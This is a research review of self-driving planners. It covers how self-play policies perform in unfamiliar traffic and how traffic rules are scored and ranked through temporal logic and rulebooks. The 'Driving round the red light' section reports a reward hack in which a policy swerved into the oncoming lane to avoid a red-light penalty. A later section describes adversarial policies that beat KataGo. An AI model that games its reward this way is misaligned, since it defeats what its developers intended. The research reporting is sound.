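Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, released in May 2026, to test how much a planner's results depend on the traffic around it. One of them, Eugene Vinitsky, had also worked on GIGAFLOW. The benchmark has two sets of 1,000 scenes each from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Random1k is a random sample, while Interactive1k contains the scenes with the most interaction, based on measures such as crossing paths, near-collisions and the number of cars nearby.

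In each scene the planner under test controls one car. It scores zero if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Otherwise it scores up to 100 for comfort and lane-keeping. The researchers then repeat the scene with eight kinds of surrounding traffic:

- IDM
- copies of a self-play policy with a simple reward
- SMART, a model that imitates recorded traffic
- an aggressive, a normal and a cautious driver, all produced by one self-play policy with adjustable reward weights
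- a mixture of those three
- log replay, in which the other cars repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does.

The table gives results on Interactive1k for the simple self-play policy, the rule-based planner PDM, and a hybrid of the two. The collision rates include only collisions the planner caused and appear to come from a single training run. The scores for self-play and the hybrid are averages over three runs.

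| Surrounding traffic | Self-play: collisions | Self-play: score | PDM: score | Hybrid: collisions | Hybrid: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play copies | 0.5% | 59 | 29 | 0.3% | 74 |
| IDM | 4.0% | 45 | 24 | 0.8% | 57 |
| SMART | 4.6% | 47 | 30 | 2.3% | 63 |
| Aggressive | 3.6% | 46 | 21 | 1.9% | 53 |
| Normal | 5.0% | 43 | 14 | 2.8% | 47 |
| Cautious | 5.1% | 40 | 8 | 3.6% | 39 |
| Mixture | 5.0% | 43 | 13 | 2.6% | 45 |
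| Log replay | 21.2% | 37 | 21 | 11.5% | 52 |

The self-play policy caused eight times as many collisions when driving among IDM cars as among its own copies. IDM cars keep to the middle of their lane and adjust their speed to the car in front. The policy hit them because they didn't behave as its copies would have, not because they were reckless. It did slightly worse in cautious traffic than in aggressive traffic.

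More training did not close the gap. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the policy saved at intervals up to 10¹¹ steps. Its collision rate stayed close to zero among copies of itself and roughly ten times higher in IDM traffic, with no steady improvement. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane alignment, widened the gap.

The log-replay figure of 21.2% needs more caution, because replayed cars can't react and some collisions with them may be impossible to avoid. It also depends heavily on the policy and the choice of scenes. The figure was 9.5% on Random1k. Cornelisse and colleagues, who used the same simulator and source of scenes, found that their plain self-play policy caused collisions with replayed traffic in only 2.1% of randomly chosen scenes. Performance fell in unfamiliar traffic in both studies, but by different amounts.

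The hybrid planner does better by using the self-play policy only as a fallback. At each step, it follows the best of PDM's candidate speed profiles unless every candidate scores zero because it would crash, leave the road or get nowhere. In that case, it simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most probable actions for one second, assuming that everyone else keeps a constant speed, and carries out the best. This cut collisions with IDM cars from 4.0% to 0.8%. It made little difference to the overall score on the older benchmarks, where the hybrid scored 92.5 on Val14 and 43.2 on interPlan, less than two points above PDM alone on each.

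BehaviorBench does not yet include traffic lights or stop signs, so its drivers cannot run a red light, except perhaps in a replayed recording. It shows that a self-play policy can fail among law-abiding drivers with unfamiliar habits. Drivers who ignore the rules are presumably harder to handle, but the benchmark does not measure that.

### Do varied rewards answer the objection?

Distelzweig and colleagues accept that GIGAFLOW's random reward weights are highly effective against this problem, and its low collision rate among IDM cars in Waymax supports that view. But GIGAFLOW is closed-source, so outside researchers have had to test the idea on their own smaller versions and have gotten weaker results.

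BehaviorBench's policy with adjustable weights, set to "normal", caused collisions with IDM cars in 3.7% of scenes, barely better than the 4.0% for the policy with a fixed, simple reward. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a similar policy for 100 billion steps and ran it through the whole benchmark. On Interactive1k it scored 67 among copies of the simple self-play policy, 59 with SMART, 56 with log replay and 49 with IDM. Its score dropped 11 points from self-play traffic to log replay, half the simple policy's 22-point drop, but it dropped 18 points from self-play traffic to IDM, slightly more than the simple policy's 14. Its most common failure was running out of time, which happened in 23% of drives, often because it kept giving way. It caused collisions in about 4% of drives.

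The policy trained on the map of Tartu also had random weights, and Sisask and colleagues checked that the weights produced different kinds of driver. Drivers with a collision penalty below 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, were involved in 49% of collisions between vehicles, although about 19% of random pairs of drivers would include one. Even so, they concluded that the policy relied too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. In Waymax, its collision rate was 2.2%, about five times GIGAFLOW's.

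Scale may explain much of the difference. The Tartu network is about a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's, and it trained on 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found that a small GIGAFLOW-style copy did worse than plain self-play, with 94.7% of drives successful instead of 99.3%. Scale may also help explain that result, because they varied only three reward weights and trained for 1.5 billion steps, compared with GIGAFLOW's trillion.

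Varied rewards therefore seem to help, and may help a great deal at GIGAFLOW's scale, but nobody outside Apple has reproduced that result. Scale also doesn't remove the limitation that every simulated driver uses the same network to pursue some version of the same reward, unlike a drunk or distracted person.

### Driving round the red light

A policy trained by self-play can also break the rules itself. Sisask and colleagues tested theirs in the CARLA simulator with the penalty for running red lights set to its maximum, and inspected 110 of its traffic-light violations. About 84% occurred because CARLA defined a violation differently from their training. In these cases, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. Their training allowed this, but CARLA counted it as an offence if the car was not yet fully inside the junction.

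The other 16% were reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. The training simulator represented a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction, and penalised any car that touched the line. The line did not extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to steer into that lane, go around the line and drive through the junction on red without a penalty.

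The researchers suggest an additional penalty for driving through the junction itself while the light is red. They were surprised that GIGAFLOW had so few red-light violations, since as far as they could tell it modelled traffic lights in much the same way.

In self-play, a loophole like this also affects the surrounding traffic, because every car uses the same policy. The simulation contains many red-light runners, but they swerve into the oncoming lane first. A policy that has practised with them may learn to treat the swerve as the sign that a car will run the light, but the car in the example keeps going straight.

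### Adding other kinds of driver

When traffic consists of copies of the policy being trained, the easiest way to vary it is to let older versions of that policy drive some of the cars, but they seem too similar to the current one to help. Wei and colleagues tried this for a further billion steps of training, and the average score on Interactive1k rose from 58.5 to 58.7. Ordinary self-play for the same number of steps also reached 58.7.

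*DriveZero* (2026) compares a policy trained as a single car among replayed and IDM traffic with one that was also trained among up to ten copies of itself. Their average results over six closed-loop tests were about the same, so adding the copies brought no consistent advantage.

Cornelisse and colleagues found that driving policies adapt to the traffic they train in. Policies trained directly among replayed human drivers caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes in that kind of traffic, but in 0.8–1.2% of scenes among copies of themselves.

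Their own remedy was to use a little human data to change the policy and leave the traffic as it was. They first trained a small imitation policy on recordings of human driving, then ran self-play with a penalty for actions to which the imitation policy gave a low probability. With 30 minutes of recordings, the rate of at-fault collisions with replayed traffic fell from 2.1% to 0.7%, and with three hours it fell to 0.6%. The share of collisions with a speed change above 15 mph, beyond which serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23% to 2%. The new policies kept longer gaps, yielded at junctions and took an average of 6.4 s to finish a scene, up from 3.8 s.

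On the 200 hardest scenes, the rate of at-fault collisions was still 2.1–2.8%. Half an hour of driving, taken only from the vehicles that made the recordings, teaches the policy how a normal driver behaves, but it probably contains no example of how to respond to somebody running a red light. Keeping more distance and driving less hurriedly might still help, since they give the policy more time to detect that the crossing car isn't slowing.

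*CounterPlay* keeps the self-play traffic but has the policy retry situations where it failed. When a simulated car crashes or runs out of time, the system returns to an earlier moment and tries again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a successful retry only if no other vehicle fares worse than before and the retry succeeds again when rerun with new randomness. The policy then learns to imitate it. After a billion steps, the average score on Interactive1k rose from 58.5 to 66.6. The gains over ordinary further training were largest in log-replay, IDM and SMART traffic.

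Most of this gain came from less waiting. The new policy completed 46% of the drives in which the old one had run out of time, while a policy trained only with further self-play completed 5%. At-fault collisions fell from 3.8% to 2.6%, but further self-play alone reduced them to 2.2%. Wei and colleagues made the policy much better at getting through unfamiliar traffic, but no safer than further self-play would have.

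### Adversarial drivers

Developers can also train some of the other drivers to cause trouble. In adversarial training, a second policy earns reward when the first one fails, so it learns to create situations that the first handles badly. This could produce a steady supply of dangerous drivers without anyone scripting them. But rewarding a driver for causing crashes does not train it to drive like a person. Marvi and colleagues write that separate adversarial policies are resource-intensive and tend to produce unrealistic behaviour.

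In the red-light example, the ego vehicle can stop before the conflict area and avoid a car that only runs the light. But an adversary could also leave its lane and ram the stopped car. The ego vehicle could have done little to prevent that crash, so the policy learns nothing useful from it, or learns to avoid junctions where another car is present. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues raise a similar objection to CARLA, where pedestrians and cyclists who dart into the road without reacting to anyone caused 20% of their policy's recorded infractions. They argue that preventing those collisions would mean drastically overfitting to that one scenario.

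Training on too many violations can also do harm, even if they are realistic. If a predictor overestimates how likely violations are, developers can correct its probabilities afterwards. A self-play policy usually doesn't output these probabilities and simply brakes too often, so developers have to correct for the extra violations during training, for example by giving the added episodes less weight.

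Uncertainty-driven self-play, which Marvi and colleagues published in October 2026, is a gentler form of the idea. In each episode, half the drivers are neutral and earn the normal reward for driving. The other half are "probing" drivers, who earn an extra reward when uncertainty about what to do rises in the three cars nearest to them. The system measures this epistemic uncertainty by running the network five times with random parts switched off and comparing the outputs. It rewards an increase in uncertainty instead of a high level because otherwise a probing driver could simply stay close to a car whose uncertainty was already high.

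Probing begins after 750 million steps of ordinary practice, halfway through training. As the neutral drivers improve, the probing drivers have to find new ways to confuse them. In the tests, every car the policy controls is neutral. The table compares the result with plain self-play. Argoverse 2 is another collection of recorded driving.

| Test | Score, plain | Score, uncertainty-driven | Collisions, plain | Collisions, uncertainty-driven |
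|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo scenes, policy drives all cars | 99.3% | 99.4% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| nuPlan Val14, others replayed | 98.0% | 99.1% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Argoverse 2, others replayed | 78.0% | 82.4% | 9.7% | 9.8% |

The scores improved in all three tests, and most on the data least like the training scenes. But the collision rate rose in two tests and barely changed in the third, so the improvement came from reaching the goal more often. The score is supposed to count only drives that end at the goal without a collision, yet on Val14 the score and the collision rate add up to more than 100%, so they can't be shares of the same set of drives.

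The score on the Waymo scenes stayed the same when a quarter of the drivers were probing instead of half, but fell to 99.0% with three-quarters probing. It fell to 98.8% without the initial period of ordinary practice. Both of these lower scores were worse than that of plain self-play.

The reward contains no traffic rules, and Marvi and colleagues say the resulting driving does not necessarily respect lanes or right of way. The probing drivers try to be confusing, which only sometimes means breaking a rule. The method is therefore untested against drivers who run red lights.

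### What happened in Go

Cornelisse and colleagues contrast driving with zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, they write, self-play is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. Research on the board game Go suggests that self-play isn't always enough even in zero-sum games.

KataGo is a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. Its main trick was to let KataGo surround a group of the opponent's stones, then surround KataGo's ring of stones in turn. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. A human expert could learn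 the trick and use it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other strong programs that the opponent had never played.

KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself, but training gave its copies little incentive to play this way, so it had hardly practised the resulting positions. Similarly, a driving policy trained among copies that always stop at red lights gets no practice with drivers who run them.

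Attempts to fix the weakness have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network design. Some of the defended programs could resist known attacks, but none withstood a new adversary trained against it. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the same encircling trick.

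Other drivers don't search for a policy's weaknesses, so they should expose them much less often than KataGo's opponent, which was trained to find them. A driving policy can also slow down to escape a bad situation, which a Go program can't do. But the failed defences are relevant to any developer who adds rule-breaking drivers to the simulation, because a policy that has practised with cars that run the light at a steady 15 m/s may still fail when a driver brakes as if to stop, then accelerates across the line.

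## Measuring and ranking rule violations

A planner can weigh a traffic rule against other aims only if developers have turned the rule into numbers, and a careless choice of numbers can defeat the rule's purpose. For example, the self-play policy that steered around the red light never touched the coloured line that represented the light, so it broke no rule by the only measure used in its training.

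"Never cross the stop line on red" is easy to program but too crude for real junctions. A more flexible encoding has to meet six requirements:

- It must grade violations. Creeping 20 cm over a stop line is not as bad as driving through the junction at 14 m/s.
- It must rank rules that conflict, so that the vehicle can cross a solid line to avoid hitting somebody.
- It must allow exceptions, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.
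- It must give vague terms such as "safe distance" a value that software can calculate.
- It must vary by place, because traffic laws and driving customs do.
- It must treat a rule as an expectation about other people that can fail. A green light gives the ego vehicle priority, but it doesn't make the crossing car stop.

Temporal logic helps mainly with grading violations, and rulebooks help with ranking them and handling local variation. How to treat exceptions and vague terms depends more on the wording of the law.

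### Turning a rule into a number

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its most useful operators for traffic rules are "always", written G, and "eventually", written F. A speed limit of 50 km/h over the next ten seconds becomes

G[0, 10] (v(t) < 50),

where v(t) is the car's speed in km/h after t seconds. This statement is either true or false, but the formula also yields a satisfaction margin, a number saying by how much the car meets the rule (positive) or breaks it (negative):

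margin = the smallest value of 50 − v(t) for t between 0 and 10.

Under a 50 km/h limit, a car that peaks at 47 km/h has a margin of 3 km/h, and one that peaks at 60 km/h has a margin of −10 km/h. "Always" takes the smallest margin over time because a single violation breaks the rule, while "eventually" takes the largest because the condition only has to be met once. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "or" takes the larger, so software can calculate the margin of a long rule from its parts. Papers on temporal logic usually call the margin "robustness". *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) also describes a version measured in time, which reflects how well a plan tolerates events happening early or late.

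Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used margins for three German motorway rules as the reward in reinforcement learning. They argue that yes-or-no compliance is too coarse because it leaves no room for reasonable deviations, such as briefly speeding to avoid an obstacle. Their safe-distance rule gives the ego vehicle a fixed time to restore the gap if another car cuts in, so the other driver's action doesn't immediately put the ego vehicle in violation.

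One weakness of the margin is that it depends only on the worst moment. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) suggests measuring speeding by the time spent above the limit, or by that time multiplied by the largest excess. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) squares the largest excess. The table applies these measures to two cars over ten seconds with a limit of 50 km/h.

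| Measure | Car A: 60 km/h for 2 s, then 50 | Car B: 55 km/h for 10 s | Worse car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | broken | broken | neither |
| Satisfaction margin | −10 km/h | −5 km/h | A |
| Largest excess, squared | 100 | 25 | A |
| Time above the limit | 2 s | 10 s | B |
| Time × largest excess | 20 | 50 | B |

Squaring the speeding score never changes which of two cars ranks worse, so it matters only if developers add the result to other penalties. But the ranking can depend on whether they measure the largest excess over the limit or the time spent above it, and the logic doesn't specify which to use.

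Developers also have to choose which quantity to measure. For the crossing car in the red-light example, the braking it has in reserve would be a better measure than the more obvious one, its distance from the stop line. The reserve is the car's assumed maximum braking of 8 m/s² minus the braking it needs to stop at the line. It starts at 5.2 m/s² and falls to 2.1 m/s² at 1.39 s, the ego vehicle's last chance to stop before the conflict area. The car is then still 19 m from the line, which sounds comfortable, but its reserve reaches zero at 1.73 s, almost a second before it crosses.

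### Rulebooks

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. In a rulebook, a rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more, where zero means full compliance. An outcome includes the movements of the ego vehicle and everyone else in the scene. Developers can write the function by hand or learn it from data. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that if a collision is unavoidable, the car slows down as much as it can.

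A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with an order of priority, which can be partial. Developers can rank one rule above another, rank them equally or leave them unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) ranks avoiding collisions above using turn signals correctly, and gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of an unranked pair.

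The order of the rules determines which outcomes are better. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule r that x breaks more than y does (r(x) > r(y)), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ that x breaks less (r′(x) < r′(y)).

If all the rules are ranked in a single order, the planner compares outcomes the way we alphabetize words. It starts with the top rule and uses each lower rule only to break ties. If some rules are unranked, the planner may be unable to compare some pairs of outcomes, and it can then choose either one.

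### The blocked lane

Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose lane is partly blocked by an obstacle. Its four possible trajectories are to stay behind the obstacle (a), squeeze past within its lane (b), cross the lane boundary to pass with more room (c), or do the same by a longer route (d). Four rules apply, and all except path length have a score of either 0 or 1.

| Rule | a: stay behind | b: squeeze past | c: cross the boundary | d: cross, longer route |
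|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't get blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep to the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep clear of obstacles | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

Suppose the blockage rule ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and obstacle clearance in between and unranked relative to each other. Then trajectory a is the worst because the other three do better on the top rule. Trajectory c beats d because they differ only in length and c is shorter. But b can't be compared with c or d, because b breaks the clearance rule, c and d break the lane rule, and neither rule outranks the other.

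The ranking of those two rules determines which path the car takes. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a, and the car squeezes past. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the order is c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the boundary. In planning tests for nuTonomy's research car, swapping these priorities changed the planned path in the same way.

### When every option breaks a rule

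Some planners treat certain rules as hard limits and discard any plan that breaks one. If every plan breaks one, they have nothing left to choose from. The rule-based planner PDM has a similar weakness in its scoring, because a crash can reduce a plan's score to zero whether the impact is gentle or severe.

In a rulebook, no outcome counts as infeasible. Censi and colleagues reason that even if every possible outcome is catastrophic, the vehicle still has to act, and it should choose the least bad option. In the red-light example, an ego vehicle that starts braking at 1.73 s can't stop before the conflict area. Braking and carrying on would both break a rule against entering the area, so that rule can't be used to rank them. Braking does better on a score based on kinetic energy, since the vehicle would enter at 7.5 m/s instead of 14 m/s, with 29% of the energy.

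Censi and colleagues also simulated an unavoidable collision. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in the ego vehicle's lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving slowly towards it. The ego vehicle was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the ego vehicle swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When the rulebook ranked collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault as worse than those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

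Under the second rulebook, the planner therefore accepted a faster impact to avoid being at fault. The difference in speed may have been small in this test, but the ranking doesn't limit it. A planner that strictly followed the ranking would choose a deadly crash with a wrong-way driver over scraping a law-abiding driver's door.

### Strict priority and weighted penalties

With any two strictly ranked rules, a tiny gain on the higher one outweighs any loss on the lower one. Suppose the clearance rule requires 1 m. One path stays in the lane and passes a parked car at 0.99 m. Another passes at 1 m but puts the ego vehicle half a metre into the oncoming lane. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the second path is preferred because of one extra centimetre of clearance, and it would still be preferred if it put the whole vehicle in the oncoming lane.

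The usual alternative is to add up weighted penalties. With 10 points for each metre of missing clearance and 1 point for each metre over the line, the first path gets 0.1 points and the second 0.5, so the car stays in its lane. It would cross the line only if staying in lane left it more than 5 cm short of the required clearance.

Weights have the opposite fault, since enough of a minor violation can outweigh a serious one. If each second of delay adds a fixed penalty, the planner will pass dangerously close to a pedestrian to avoid a long enough delay. Developers can choose weights that make this unlikely in the scenes they test, but they may miss a scene where the weighted sum still favors the more serious violation.

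A rulebook can combine weighted penalties with strict priority. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* describes weighted penalties as the case where all rules have equal rank, and strict priority as the case where each rule has its own rank. Developers could, for example, merge comfort and lane centring into one weighted sum and give collisions strict priority over it.

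Weights can also reproduce strict priority exactly if each rule counts only as met or broken. For four ranked rules, weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 are enough, because breaking the top rule adds a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) builds a reward on this principle, so that its planner can optimise a single score. The method doesn't work for graded violations, because a small enough violation of the top rule will be penalised less than a large violation of a lower rule, however large the top rule's weight.

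*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) avoids weighting the ranks against each other by solving the problem repeatedly. The controller first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes rules according to their priority while keeping the violations as small as possible. It never relaxes the vehicle's physical limits, such as maximum braking. The same procedure can judge a completed drive, which fails if the controller can find another one that breaks the ranked rules less.

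Strict priority is hardest to defend when outcomes are uncertain. If the top rule scores the expected harm from collisions, almost any car approaching on the side road is a reason to slow down at a green light. Slowing reduces the expected harm a little, even if only one driver in 100,000 would run the red. Only another collision risk, such as a crash from behind, could outweigh that reduction, however much time the car loses. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) extend rulebooks to uncertain outcomes. Without such an extension, someone has to choose a threshold below which a strict rulebook counts a risk as zero.

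### Ranked rules in real time

A car has to replan several times a second, which leaves little time to solve the same problem once per rank. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) chose speed over strict priority in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their controller sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers and solves one optimisation problem every 0.1 s, looking 3 s ahead. It squares the size of each tier's violation and multiplies the result by 10⁸ for safety, 10⁵ for regulation, 10² for comfort and 1 for efficiency.

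The controller squares each violation, which leaves these weights much further from strict priority than they look. It penalises a safety violation 1,000 times as heavily as a regulatory violation of the same numerical size, so a regulatory violation about 32 times as large (the square root of 1,000) carries the same penalty. The units matter too, because the controller measures collision risk as the shortfall in squared distance from a 3 m buffer and speeding in metres per second. By these formulas, coming 1 cm inside the buffer for one time step carries the same penalty as driving 1.9 m/s over the limit. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that their weights favour the higher tiers without guaranteeing them strict priority.

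The controller took a median of 28 ms to find a plan on a workstation. Without a time limit, the slowest solution took 5.74 s. With a 90 ms limit, after which it uses the best plan found so far, the controller took at most 104 ms and hit the limit in about 12% of attempts.

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested it on 150 complex scenes in Waymax, with IDM cars as the surrounding traffic. Its average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was 93.6%, almost the same as the 93.7% for a replay of the human driver. A simple reactive controller reached 91.8%. A PDM-style planner reached 91.5%, but its version of the route took it off the road in 26% of the scenes.

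The tiers seem to have helped. With all four weights set to 10⁴, average compliance was 0.91 percentage points below the human replay, compared with 0.04 points for the tiered version. Raising all four weights to 10⁸ made the shortfall 1.03 points, so the improvement came from ranking the rules, not from punishing violations more heavily.

But these averages hide the trade-offs that a ranking is supposed to prevent. The controller did better than the replay at keeping its following distance, by 2.6 points, but worse at staying off surfaces where cars can't drive, by 2.9 points, at obeying the speed limit, by 2.3, and at staying on the drivable road, by 2.1. The rulebook used to score the drives ranks both rules about where the car may drive well above following distance, yet a plain average lets a gain on the lower-ranked rule cancel a loss on the higher-ranked ones. The losses were concentrated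 in the scenes where the controller's path differed most from the human's.

The controller also records at every step how far it has relaxed each of its rules. After a crash, investigators could see whether it had relaxed the rules on distance, speed or lane position. But the record would not cover 12 of the 25 rules used in the scoring, including stopping at stop signs and yielding to traffic with priority, because they have no term of their own in the controller.

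### Relaxing rules when the road is blocked

A simpler approach keeps ordinary weighted penalties and changes them when the car gets stuck. In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) present RAD, a rule-based planner built on PDM. When RAD detects a blockage, it reduces the penalties for driving against the direction of traffic and for leaving the permitted driving area, so that it can choose a short detour round the obstacle.

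On interPlan, where PDM mostly got stuck behind obstacles, RAD scored 72 and PDM scored 42. On the routine scenes of Val14, RAD scored 92.3 and PDM 92.1, so RAD's new abilities did not harm ordinary driving. Combining RAD with LAD, a planner based on a small language model, raised the interPlan score only to 74.

Relaxing the rules accounts for little of RAD's improvement. RAD also searches for new routes at every step, considers neighbouring lanes (including oncoming ones), and gets credit for ending up closer to its destination. Ghosh and colleagues tested the last stages separately on other interPlan scenes. The score rose from 84.3 to 90.2 when they added the destination credit, and then to 93.0 when they added rule relaxation. A planner that can't change lanes gains nothing from permission to cross the line, so PDM's poor results reflect its limited choice of paths more than rigid rules.

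Such a switch also depends on recognising a blockage correctly. A queue at a red light looks much like a row of parked cars, and a car that relaxed its rules there would overtake the queue in the oncoming lane. A rulebook with the blockage rule ranked highest has the same problem, because its score for "blocked" has to distinguish an obstacle that will stay from traffic that will soon move.

### How well a ranking matches human judgement

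Chang and colleagues defined violation scores for 19 driving rules and sorted the rules into ranked groups. Safety-critical rules such as avoiding collisions come first, followed by rules about road layout, rules that make traffic safer and smoother, rules that make the car's behaviour predictable, and precautionary measures. Progress and comfort come last.

In one of their simulated scenes, an oncoming car turned left across the ego vehicle's path. In one run, the ego vehicle hit the car, breaking the rules on collisions, clearance and time to collision. In another, it swerved and avoided the crash, but left the drivable area, its lane and the correct side of the road. Each run broke three rules, so counting violations would make them equal, while the ranking ranks the collision as worse than the swerve.

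Chang and colleagues compared the ranking with human judgement using an existing data set in which people chose between pairs of trajectories in 92 scenes. Their rulebook agreed with the majority on 80.9% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for an earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree and 82.3% for a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, trained on these human choices. The typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so a score in the low eighties is close to human performance. The comparison left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data.

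Allowing a different order of groups in each scene, with the safety-critical rules still fixed at the top, raised agreement to 86.0%. Even with the best possible order for every scene, the rulebook disagreed with the majority on one pair in seven. Chang and colleagues seem to have calculated the 86.0% from the same human choices they used to pick the orders, so it probably overstates how well such orders would work in new scenes.

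The default order failed in one scene where pedestrians walked up close to the car. It ranked clearance above predictability, so it favoured evasive moves such as a lane change. Most people wanted the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had closed the gap. Chang and colleagues suggest that the rules should distinguish violations the ego vehicle causes from those that others cause. This would also help with rule-breaking drivers, though the unavoidable-collision test shows what can happen if fault counts for more than harm.

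The 19 rules don't include stopping at red lights or giving way at junctions. The agreement with human judgement therefore comes mostly from rules about collisions, distances and position on the road, and may not extend to decisions about right of way.

### Who should set the order

Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the rules and rankings that concern safety and liability, after informed public debate. Manufacturers would fill in the rest. The researchers worked for a company that would have to follow those regulations. Its production software had about 15 rules at the time, and they estimated that covering all traffic law in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

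There is a good reason not to let manufacturers decide how liability is ranked. A company may have to pay for crashes its cars cause but not for those other drivers cause, so it gains from ranking avoiding fault above preventing harm. Its passengers and the people in other cars might prefer the opposite order.

A regulator could fix the top of a rulebook's order and let each manufacturer make only three kinds of change: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that these changes never reverse a preference the original rulebook already expressed. A city that wanted a high-ranking rule of its own, such as giving way to trams, would have to insert it above existing rules, which the proof doesn't cover.

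Chang and colleagues order the rules another way, with an algorithm that swaps groups of rules until the ranking best matches human choices. A regulator could use this ranking to see where its own order departs from what people expect. The ranking is a weaker basis for setting that order, because the annotators judged the pedestrian scene as onlookers rather than as the pedestrian.

Whoever ranks the rules would also have to decide how to measure each violation. Chang and colleagues changed the rule about the correct side of the road to check only the centre of the car instead of the whole car. This changed the rulebook's preference for 69 pairs of trajectories, even though the priorities stayed the same. If a regulation fixed the ranking but let manufacturers choose the formulas, they would still have considerable control over what their cars do.

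## Exceptions and vague wording in traffic law

Before developers can measure or rank violations of a traffic rule, they have to decide what the rule requires, because the statute is too imprecise to copy directly. Legislators write traffic law for human drivers, who use common sense, and for judges, who settle unclear cases. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) gives one reason for the imprecision: courts must be able to judge a case even when evidence is missing. A self-driving car records its surroundings in detail, so its software can apply a far more exact rule once someone has written it.

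Manufacturers need such rules to get their vehicles approved. United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it drives. In *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022), Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues describe their attempt, with a carmaker and a law firm, to write down the German rules for motorway driving. They identified more than 160 relevant rules and turned 111 of them into formulas, using over 600 terms. Fewer than 60 terms could not be fully defined, about half of them because they were vague legal concepts, but these left 38% of the formulas incomplete.

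### How much distance is sufficient

German law requires drivers to keep, "generally", enough distance from the vehicle in front to be able to stop behind it even if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer and colleagues express this as the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's braking distance:

d = v² / (2a) + v × t − v_p² / (2a_p),

where v and a are the follower's speed and maximum braking, t is its reaction time, and v_p and a_p are the speed and maximum braking of the vehicle in front. In their tests the follower could brake at 10 m/s² and react in 0.3 s, and the vehicle in front could brake at 10.5 m/s². If both travel at 120 km/h, the required distance is 55.6 + 10.0 − 52.9 = 12.7 m.

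German drivers would find that distance very short. *Table of fines*, a guide to German traffic penalties, gives the rule of thumb "half the speedometer", which means 60 m at 120 km/h. Most of the difference comes from the assumptions about the car. With braking of 8 m/s² and a reaction time of 1 s, the same formula requires 50 m. The formula follows closely from the wording of the law, but the law doesn't specify its values, and Maierhofer and colleagues describe theirs as user-defined.

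They used court practice mainly for other rules. For the distance rule they cite only the German statute and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, but for the rule against passing on the right they also cite a legal commentary. A car may pass on the right if the traffic to its left is queuing, moving slowly or jammed, and the car is only slightly faster. They set "slightly" at 20 km/h and defined a queue as at least three vehicles moving at 60 km/h or less. This use of legal sources is unusual. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff (2022), in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, cite nine earlier formalisations of traffic rules and note that only two considered court decisions and feedback from lawyers.

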